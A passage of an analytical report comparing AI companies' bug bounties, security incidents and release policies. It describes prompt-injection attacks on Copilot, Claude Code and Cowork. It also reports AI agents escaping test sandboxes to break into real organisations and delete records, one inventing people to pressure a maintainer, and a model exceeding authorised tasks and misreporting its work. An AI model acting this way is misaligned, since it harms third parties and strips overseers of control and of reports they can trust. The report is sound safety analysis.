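Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on April 7, 2026, similarly excludes prompt injections "that do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker". It covers the consumer versions of Copilot. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant that EchoLeak attacked, had its own bounty from February 17 to March 18, 2026, open only to participants in a live hacking event. At a similar event in spring 2025, Microsoft doubled its Copilot rewards for prompt injections that, like EchoLeak, stole a user's data without the user doing anything.

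Meta accepts bug bounty reports about privacy and security problems in its language models, such as ways to extract their training data. xAI asks people to email its safety team about prompt injections and jailbreaks, and reserves its bounty for product security flaws.

| Company and date of rules | Ordinary software flaws | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks | Biological misuse | Highest payment | Entry and secrecy |
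|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (March 2026; biology July 2026) | Yes | If it hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time | Not in the public programmes | Universal jailbreaks, in a private bounty | $100,000 for security, $7,500 for safety, $50,000 for biology | Public, except biology: application and confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic (May 2026; jailbreak bounty 2026) | Yes | Not named in the policy | Not in the public programme | Universal jailbreaks, in a private bounty | $35,000 for jailbreaks | Public, except jailbreaks: application or invitation, and confidentiality agreement |
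| Google, AI products (October 2025) | Yes | If it harms a victim | No | No | $30,000 | Public |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot (April 2026) | Yes | If it affects someone other than the attacker | Normally no | Normally no | $30,000 | Public, with coordinated disclosure |
| Meta (payments May 2026; scope page undated) | Yes | Only as a privacy or security flaw | No (July 2025) | No (July 2025) | $300,000, across all products | Public |
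| xAI (contact file valid to June 2026) | Yes | By email, outside the bounty | By email, outside the bounty | By email, outside the bounty | No figure in the contact file | Bounty hosted on HackerOne |

Asking who is harmed makes sense for a company protecting its customers, since someone who jailbreaks their own chatbot does not endanger another customer's files. It works badly for jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon, because the victims may never have used the product. Of these six companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer bounties specifically for biological jailbreaks.

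Researchers can sometimes sell a jailbreak elsewhere. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a bounty called 0DIN for flaws in other companies' AI. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $5,000 to $15,000 for an attack that makes an AI app run unauthorized commands. These jailbreaks need not be universal, so the prices are not comparable with the biology prizes. But they suggest that an ordinary jailbreak is worth much less than an attack that hijacks an app, even to a buyer that sells neither the model nor the app.

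Confidentiality also makes the private programmes harder to assess. Anthropic's public programme supports researchers' right to publish a flaw, but asks them to wait for the company's written confirmation first. Participants in OpenAI's biology bounty can't reveal even an unsuccessful prompt. That rule helps keep dangerous information private, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether OpenAI judged a submission fairly.

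### A flaw that works 8% of the time

OpenAI's 50% rule can exclude flaws that would be very useful to an attacker. Suppose an email with a planted instruction hijacks an assistant in 8% of tries, far below the 50% threshold. If an attacker sends ten such emails and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%. A public web page that many assistants read would give the attacker even more chances.

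The result also depends on what OpenAI counts as one try. If a researcher could submit ten independent emails as one attack, the 8% flaw would pass, because any single-email success rate above 6.7% gives better than even odds that at least one of the ten will succeed.

Tests have found weaknesses in about this range. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, got past Opus 5 in only one computer-use scenario, where just under 8% of its attempts worked. Shade varied its attacks, so some may have been more reliable than that average. Rehberger's main attack on Claude Code succeeded in three of five runs, which would have met a 50% rule if Anthropic had one.

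Five or ten runs are too few to apply the rule accurately. An attack that works 40% of the time has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten runs, and so appearing to pass. One that works 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of falling short.

According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, OpenAI's detailed rules do allow exceptions for "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact, if the researcher shows that the result was not a fluke. For the 8% flaw, about eight successes in 100 runs would be convincing. But the researcher must do this work without knowing whether OpenAI will pay. The post argues that 50% is far too high a bar, since a flaw that works in only one scenario can still cause substantial damage.

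The universal jailbreak bounties have a similar effect. If a jailbreak gets an answer to each of OpenAI's five questions 80% of the time, and the results are independent, it gets all five in a single pass only 33% of the time. Requiring all five answers is easier to defend than the 50% rule, because building a weapon takes many steps and a jailbreak that works on many questions is more dangerous than one that works on only one. Still, someone who is stuck on one step needs only one answer. OpenAI can choose to give smaller awards for partial success.

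### Why companies set limits

Google excludes jailbreaks because it does not consider a reward programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It wants users to report such issues through the product, with details of the model and the context. OpenAI has described the generation of forbidden content as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". An engineer can repair a faulty permission check, but a report of another phrase that gets past a model's safeguards may only add a little training data.

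Companies also want to avoid paying repeatedly for the same problem. Anthropic rewards only the first report of a flaw, and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. In May it warned that it would probably close reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompts as duplicates, because it was already working on a broader fix. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for a type of flaw while it is investigating broad mitigations for it.

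Without rules against duplicate reports, a researcher could submit hundreds of rewordings of one attack. But nearly all prompt injections exploit the same basic weakness in the model, so a company that strictly treated reports with the same underlying cause as duplicates could reject almost every new injection. It would be fairer to treat attacks as distinct if they get past different safeguards or reach different data.

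Checking reports, known as triage, is also expensive. On October 1, 2026, Google suspended new product reports to its open-source software bounty until 2027. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google has a separate programme for flaws linked to its AI products, and encouraged researchers to use its other bounties in the meantime. The Internet Bug Bounty had already paused submissions because of AI-generated reports, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

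Companies have responded by asking for more proof. In its Android and Chrome programmes, Google now prefers a short report with a working demonstration. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close theoretical reports written by AI.

Unreliable attacks take longer to check. A reviewer needs four runs to have a 90% chance of seeing an attack work at least once if it succeeds half the time, but 28 if it succeeds 8% of the time. That is a good reason for a strict rule when a person has to run every test, but a weaker one when an AI company has automated testing. Anthropic's coding test with Shade involved 8,000 attempts, so rerunning a promising report 100 times should be feasible. Companies could then set rewards according to the success rate, the harm from one success and the number of people exposed.

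### Where does the money go?

OpenAI's top reward for a biological jailbreak is nearly seven times its top reward for hijacking an agent, but half its top reward for an ordinary security flaw. Google offers nothing for biological jailbreaks, and its largest rewards are for older kinds of software. A full exploit of Chrome can earn $250,000, according to SecurityWeek, and the maximum for Android is $1.5 million, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Top rewards therefore don't consistently favour catastrophic misuse over product flaws.

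Maximum rewards are also weak evidence of what a company spends. A prize that nobody wins costs nothing, and a $50,000 prize won once a year costs less than 200 rewards averaging $1,000. Many researchers receive far less than the maximum. Under its *Payout guidelines*, for instance, Meta starts with the highest amount for a category and deducts money for anything that limits the damage. A company may also set a high maximum because a flaw is rare and takes months to find.

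Actual payments are more informative, though companies publish few of them. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six flaws as of 2026. The average over the previous three months was $250, the minimum reward. Even at $7,500 each, six rewards would total $45,000, less than one biology prize. The paper's likeliest explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but it also suggests that too few people may know about the programme or that OpenAI may be keeping payments down. The strict reproducibility rule could be another cause.

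Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products by October 2025, including rewards under an earlier programme that began covering AI in 2023. It paid over $400,000 in rewards at an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. If the $430,000 includes that event, Google's ordinary AI bounty had paid very little.

AI is also a small part of Google's bounty spending. The company paid $17.1 million across all its programmes in 2025, so the $430,000 would be about 2.5% of the total even if all of it had been paid that year. The Tokyo event produced just over 70 reports, for an average of roughly $5,700 each. A cloud security event two months later produced 130 reports and paid $1.6 million, or about $12,300 per report. Cloud flaws may be more serious on average, or Google may value them more.

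Other companies' totals are less useful because they combine AI bounties with all others. Microsoft (2025) paid $17 million in the year to mid-2025, and Meta had paid about $2 million in 2026 by May.

Anthropic's 2025 challenge paid $55,000, the clearest figure for catastrophic misuse. Google's published payments for AI product flaws are almost eight times as large, but they cover a longer period, and confidentiality agreements may hide other payments for jailbreaks. More of the published money therefore went to product flaws, but too little has been published to draw a firm conclusion about the industry.

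Bounties also attract more work than their payments reflect. A single top prize in Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty would have come to about $5 for each hour participants spent. A company can therefore get a lot of testing for little money, whichever kind of flaw it is looking for.

Bounties provide little evidence of crowding out. OpenAI expanded both kinds within four months, launching a bounty for hijacked agents in March 2026 and making its biology bounty permanent in July. Reviewers' time is probably scarcer than prize money, but the surge in reports that led Google to suspend its open-source bounty had nothing to do with testing models for weapons capabilities.

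## What has gone wrong, and which tests would have caught it?

Companies pay bounties for weaknesses whether or not those weaknesses have hurt anyone. To judge whether companies neglect deployment security flaws relative to the harm the flaws cause, we also need to know what has gone wrong in practice and what would have prevented it. That might be a dangerous-capability evaluation, a prompt injection test, or an ordinary security review, in which engineers check a system's code, permissions and network connections. People tend to overestimate what tests would have caught, because anyone who knows where a flaw was can think of a test that would have found it.

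### Flaws in released products

A prompt injection test of the whole product could have found the flaw behind EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and so could a review of the filter for outgoing links. Testing whether the underlying model could help make a weapon or attack a network would not have revealed it. There is no sign that anyone used the flaw against customers, so there are no known losses.

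Anthropic disclosed several more cases in *How we contain Claude across products* in May 2026. Claude Code is supposed to ask programmers whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three flaws that let an attacker's code run before the user had answered. A programmer who downloaded a stranger's project to review it could trigger the code just by opening the project. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer before it reads a project's settings. The model's behaviour made no difference, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. An ordinary security review could have found all three flaws.

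In February 2026, a researcher in an internal red-team exercise emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt and asked the employee to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

Anthropic calls this a direct prompt injection because the instructions came from the user, who had been fooled. Most injection tests plant the attack in a web page or file, so they would have missed it. In the same post, Anthropic reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. That low rate is compatible with this attack succeeding in 24 of 25 runs, because a model that has learned to distrust web pages may still obey its user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on which files the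 agent can read and where it can send data would reliably stop such an attack. A review of the agent's permissions would have led to the same advice.

The remaining case concerns Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Someone outside Anthropic reported that a malicious file in a user's folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter let the upload through because Anthropic's own address was on its list of approved destinations. The filter now rejects requests that carry any key other than the user's. Prompt injection tests could have revealed that Claude obeyed the file, but only a review of the filter would have revealed that an approved address could also receive stolen data. Anthropic observes that its own filter failed, while the isolation software it took from elsewhere held up.

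Anthropic mentions no customer who lost data in any of these cases. Like Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, the cases show what an attacker could do. They are weak evidence of neglect, because Anthropic says its engineers have put the most effort into containing its agents, and that many of the most surprising failures also happened in that work.

Attackers have used AI products in real operations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one that the company detected and stopped. The attackers were the users, so this was misuse of the model. Better protection for the office worker's mailbox would not have prevented the campaign, but jailbreak tests and cyber capability evaluations address this kind of misuse.

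### Twenty researchers and six agents

Most published tests examine a model in a fixed scenario. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead set up six working agents, and twenty AI researchers interacted with them over two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI assistants. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, long-term memory and access to a chat server, and the agents managed their own email accounts.

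Shapira and colleagues describe eleven representative cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, ran destructive commands and accepted false identities. One agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

Prompt injection tests would have caught only some of this. The researchers planted instructions in documents and in the agents' memories, but other failures needed no hidden text, because the agent did what a stranger asked or accepted a display name as proof of identity. An ordinary security review would have caught obvious flaws in the setup, since the agents had unrestricted command-line access, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions.

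Shapira and colleagues chose those settings, so a carefully configured commercial product should do better. But they also kept the agents away from personal computers. When someone installs OpenClaw on their own machine, it can by default access all the files and passwords there.

The participants were looking for counterexamples, and one success is enough to show that a weakness exists, so the eleven cases from two weeks of testing can't be read as a failure rate. The paper also describes five attempts that the agents resisted, including an injection broadcast to several agents and a request for help with faking an email. Nobody outside the laboratory lost anything. Still, the attacks took at most 40 person-weeks, not counting the setup, which suggests that testing complete agents can uncover serious flaws with little work.

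### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

The clearest harm to outsiders came from dangerous-capability evaluations. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems when some of the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The models were looking for solutions to the test's exercises.

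Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they accessed a limited set of internal datasets, but it reports no evidence that they tampered with public models. The agents also used several accounts at other companies. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

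The damage could have been much worse. According to Fortune (2026), most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed, and whenever the agent made a potentially destructive request to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

As is usual in such tests, OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards, so preventing harm depended on isolation and monitoring alone. There had been warnings about both. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents getting internet access they were not supposed to have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about one of the hacking evaluations, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents reached the public internet again the next day.

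OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It linked the break-in to its models on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. By then Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

Checking the test for impossible tasks would also have helped. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another on an improvised message board. Agents seem to have been much more likely to look for ways to cheat when they had no legitimate way to finish a task.

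A customer using the same models would have had more protection. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its coding product could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. The product's automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

The attack succeeded partly because of flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, which a security review there might have found. Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards against misuse blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This is a more direct conflict between the two kinds of safety work than competition for staff, although Hugging Face says it is not arguing against such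 safeguards.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026.

In all four, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, it was actually online.

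| Model | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | It had been unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a company, and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | It kept maintaining that it was in a simulation |
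| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Irregular, the outside company that built these tests, gave the fictional target in the Opus 4.7 case a name that happened to match a real website. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed that the test machines were online. Anthropic lists precautions that might have prevented the incidents, including checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the runs live and reading the logs more thoroughly.

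McKerchar concludes in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that these incidents and the one at Hugging Face came down to the same security fundamentals that have mattered for three decades. He was writing for Sophos, a security supplier with an interest in that conclusion, but the details support it. Claude used basic techniques against the organisations in the first three incidents, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the website with the matching name lacked several common protections.

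In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but it has since changed its view. After editing the records and rerunning the models from various points, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

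Anthropic's alignment tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company has since built a similar scenario, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is an improvement but still too often to justify relaxing the isolation.

The safeguards in Anthropic's products would probably have prevented much of the harm. The cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake.

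### The UK AI Security Institute's case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July. As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, AISI had given the models internet access deliberately, whereas Anthropic's models were online by mistake.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project, then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

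The agent also left instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read them, so it was attempting prompt injections against deployed products during a dangerous-capability evaluation. An AI model with strong hacking skills and poor restraint can add to the threats that product security teams face.

AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The instructions for some runs also misled the agent into concluding that it could not succeed within the rules.

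AISI already used the missing protection, detailed network controls, in all its other evaluations. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it was too slow to revisit that decision as models improved. Dangerous-capability evaluations could have helped, because their results were a reason to tighten the conditions of later tests.

### Which tests would have found the weaknesses?

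| Case | Known harm to outsiders | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Prompt injection test | Ordinary security review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | None | No | Yes, on the whole product | Yes |
| Code that ran before Claude Code asked for trust | None reported | No | No | Yes |
| Credential theft through Claude Code | None, an internal exercise | No | Only with attacks that users paste in | Yes, for the excessive access |
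| File leak from Cowork | None reported | No | Yes, for the model's behaviour | Yes, for the filter |
| *Agents of Chaos* | None, a laboratory study | No | Some of the failures | Yes, for permissions and identity |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Stolen credentials, code and data | A general warning | No | Yes, for some of the weaknesses |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Break-ins, stolen data and deleted records | A general warning | No | Yes, for the open connection |
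| AISI's exercise | None found | A general warning | No | Yes, for access and monitoring |

In the table, "a general warning" means that a capability test could show that a model might escape or attack outsiders, but not which protection would fail. For example, SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI published in March 2026, measures whether agents can break out of isolated environments. A high score would be a good reason to strengthen the isolation, but engineers would still have to find the weak points.

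An ordinary security review could have helped in every case. The column makes such reviews look better than they should, partly because of hindsight and partly because "security review" covers far more activities than "prompt injection test" does. In OpenAI's case, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in another company's software, which a normal review might well have missed, though it could have found that the environment relied too heavily on that software. The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests would have been much easier to catch.

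The reviews would often have taken only modest extra work. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, and Anthropic says that some solutions may be simple. By the standard set out earlier, this is evidence of a shortage of ordinary security work on test environments, because the extra work would have prevented real losses. None of the losses described here resulted from a lack of prompt injection tests on a released product.

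The companies had neglected the security of their hacking tests too. This weakens a simple version of the crowding-out claim, in which companies look after their tests for weapons and hacking capabilities at the expense of everything else. If the evaluations do draw engineers away from other security work, this also harms the evaluations.

The harm in July also depended on whether the models would attack without permission, which a test of hacking skill does not measure. AISI has begun to measure this directly, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Results like these help people who secure products, because customers also give agents difficult tasks and internet access.

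### Why the known losses are a poor guide

In the incidents described above, the tests did more damage than the products. But investigators can examine a test far more thoroughly than a customer's mailbox, so we can't conclude that products are safer.

Anthropic keeps full transcripts of its evaluations, but it found its first three incidents only because it read about OpenAI's incidents and then reviewed 141,006 of its own runs. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had noticed nothing. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

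A hijacked assistant leaves much less evidence. Anthropic's engineers explain that once planted text has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The victim may notice nothing, as in the ShadowLeak demonstration, and the company may have no right to read the victim's files to investigate. Product flaws therefore become public mostly when a researcher demonstrates them, and the table lists "none" under harm even where an attacker could have used the same flaw unnoticed.

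Publicity also affects how people count incidents. Irregular says that all the later disclosures by its customers concern the same issue that Anthropic first reported on July 30. These announcements could defensibly be counted as several incidents, but counting them as one, by their shared cause, better measures how many protections were missing.

Records also go out of date. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that mentions three organisations and dates the events from April to July, leaving out the January incident.

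Larger collections have a different problem because they can mix real incidents with research. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), a dataset released in June, contains 7,725 entries of both kinds, ranging from prompt injections to deepfakes. If researchers demonstrate a new technique on ten products, that could add ten entries even if nobody was harmed, so the total is closer to a measure of interest in AI security than of harm.

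### Missing denominators

We can't judge how risky an activity is from a count of incidents, even a perfect one, unless we also know how many times something could have gone wrong. The test incidents are unusual because some of these figures are public.

Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, which is about 1,900 times as often. We can infer little about the two organisations from this difference because they counted different things. Anthropic's total covers a wide variety of runs in which Claude might have been able to get online, while AISI's comes from one difficult exercise with open internet access. AISI also counted failed attempts.

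The choice of model matters too. At AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, both in one of its 35 runs (3%), while Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). An average over all seven models would hide this difference.

For prompt injection, the equivalent denominator is the number of times an assistant read an attacker's text in ordinary use. No such figure accompanies any of the product flaws above. System cards give success rates, but the number of successful attacks also depends on how many planted instructions assistants read. At a success rate of 0.2%, about two attacks a year will succeed if customers' assistants read a thousand planted instructions a year, and about 20,000 if they read ten million. A company that does not know which figure is closer to the truth cannot work out how much to spend on prevention.

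### Catastrophes that have not happened

Incident records are least useful for the dangers that many capability evaluations address. They include no epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help, and it would be absurd to wait for one before testing whether models can give such help.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues estimated a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe within five years, or about 4.7% a year if the risk is constant. If they were right, the first year had about a 95% chance of passing without one, compared with nearly 100% if the true risk was almost zero. These probabilities are so close that a year without a catastrophe shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

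Safeguards that companies added because of capability evaluations might also explain the absence of a catastrophe. Lists of incidents don't include people whom a classifier stopped from getting help with a pathogen or attackers whose poisoned emails failed, so defenders of both kinds of work can claim successes that nobody can count.

Near misses help a little with this problem. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code prevented an attack on everyone who used that project. A list of losses would omit this case, but we can learn more from it about how a large cyberattack might begin than from a year without incidents.

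## Which test results can stop a release, and what do laws require?

Formal rules might explain why some tests get more attention than others. If a company must add safeguards after a bad result on a weapons test but has no obligation after a bad result on a prompt injection test, its managers have a reason to put the weapons test first. This explanation holds only if the rules are lopsided in this way and change how companies spend their effort.

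### What the companies' own policies require

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical capability also needs them during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

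OpenAI's autonomy evaluations carry lighter consequences than its biology or hacking tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, explains that a High rating in biology and chemistry triggers security controls and, for released models, protections against misuse. A High rating in cybersecurity triggers the same safeguards, and probably also safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely in-house. A High rating in AI self-improvement triggers only security controls. Long-range autonomy triggers no safeguards because OpenAI lists it as an area for research.

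Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Prompt injection easily meets the first two conditions. But a hijacked mailbox falls far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, so prompt injection's absence from the list of tracked risks follows from the framework's purpose.

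Anthropic's policy is weaker on delay than many people assume. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. As late as May 2025, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

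Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, firmly commits the company to delay in only two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs.

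Outside those situations, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing and remains free to do so, according to the record of changes in Anthropic (2026). Crossing the first weapons threshold still leads to measures such as classifiers, restricted access and red teaming, but the policy doesn't automatically stop the release.

The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework works more like OpenAI's. It defines Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches a level that concerns misuse, Google has to write a safety case, and a governance body has to accept it before general release.

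None of the three policies sets a required level of resistance to prompt injection, though they do create a need for jailbreak resistance. Anthropic's policy could cover prompt injection indirectly. Its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers systems that could carry out sabotage "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". An attacker who hijacked one of Anthropic's internal agents could presumably direct it toward sabotage, so a thorough risk report should consider the possibility. The same reasoning would not apply to an attack on an agent that handles an office worker's mailbox.

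In these policies, "security" mostly means protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief with the weights could run the model without any safeguards. For its higher weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect weights at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the think tank RAND, a level meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Protecting the weights this way would not stop a company's assistant from obeying instructions in strangers' emails.

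### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for keeping to the tasks users had authorised, and that its accounts of its own work also fell short, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the model went beyond what users had asked without asking for further directions. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on keeping to authorised tasks and one on describing its own work.

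These were alignment tests, which measured what the model tended to do for an ordinary user with no attacker involved, so they were neither dangerous-capability evaluations nor prompt injection tests. Customers would have noticed both problems, which can cause harm unrelated to weapons. For example, an agent might delete a programmer's folder that it had no permission to touch, then report that all went well.

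The published statements do not connect the decision to any capability threshold, which weakens the idea that only thresholds can stop a release. But a capability result may have made the alignment tests matter more. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, and the company discusses alignment and monitoring in the same post as the stronger safeguards that rating requires. A model that exceeds its instructions is much more dangerous if it can break into well-protected networks. OpenAI had already announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and needed an approach that went beyond its current framework.

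The delay was fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited weeks longer than planned for a better model.

Containment failures have also interrupted OpenAI's work. After the break-in at Hugging Face and the first signs that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18 its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which takes those dates from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also reports that models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before each new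 stage, from research to employee use to public release.

Engineers spent part of these pauses on ordinary security. OpenAI isolated risky workloads from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. Testing for dangerous capabilities had made this work urgent. The work protected OpenAI's research systems but did little directly for customers.

### Have prompt injection results delayed anything?

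Security flaws have held back features. In August 2025, Anthropic launched an extension that let Claude operate the Chrome browser, but limited it to 1,000 subscribers at first and gave prompt injection as a main reason. In its tests, attacks had succeeded 23.6% of the time without added safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. By the time Anthropic opened the extension to all paying subscribers in December, it had reported a rate of 1.4% with improved safeguards, although on a different test.

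OpenAI made a smaller concession in July 2025, when it launched an agent that could browse the web and use a computer for a customer. The company switched off the agent's access to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, so that planted instructions could not make the agent reveal what was stored there.

There seems to be no public case of a company shelving a whole model because of a prompt injection result. A likelier reason than neglect is that a company can keep a vulnerable model out of the browser, or remove its access to private files, and still sell it for other work. This is harder with a model that can explain how to make a pathogen, or one that misreports its own actions everywhere. Decisions about prompt injection therefore naturally fall to product teams, and a search for cancelled models will miss most of them.

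No published policy required either decision. Anthropic could have opened its extension to everyone in August 2025 without breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy. Customers have no figure for what rate the company would consider too high.

### American state laws

GovAI describes the companies' policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If the policies are lopsided, lawmakers may have carried the imbalance into the laws.

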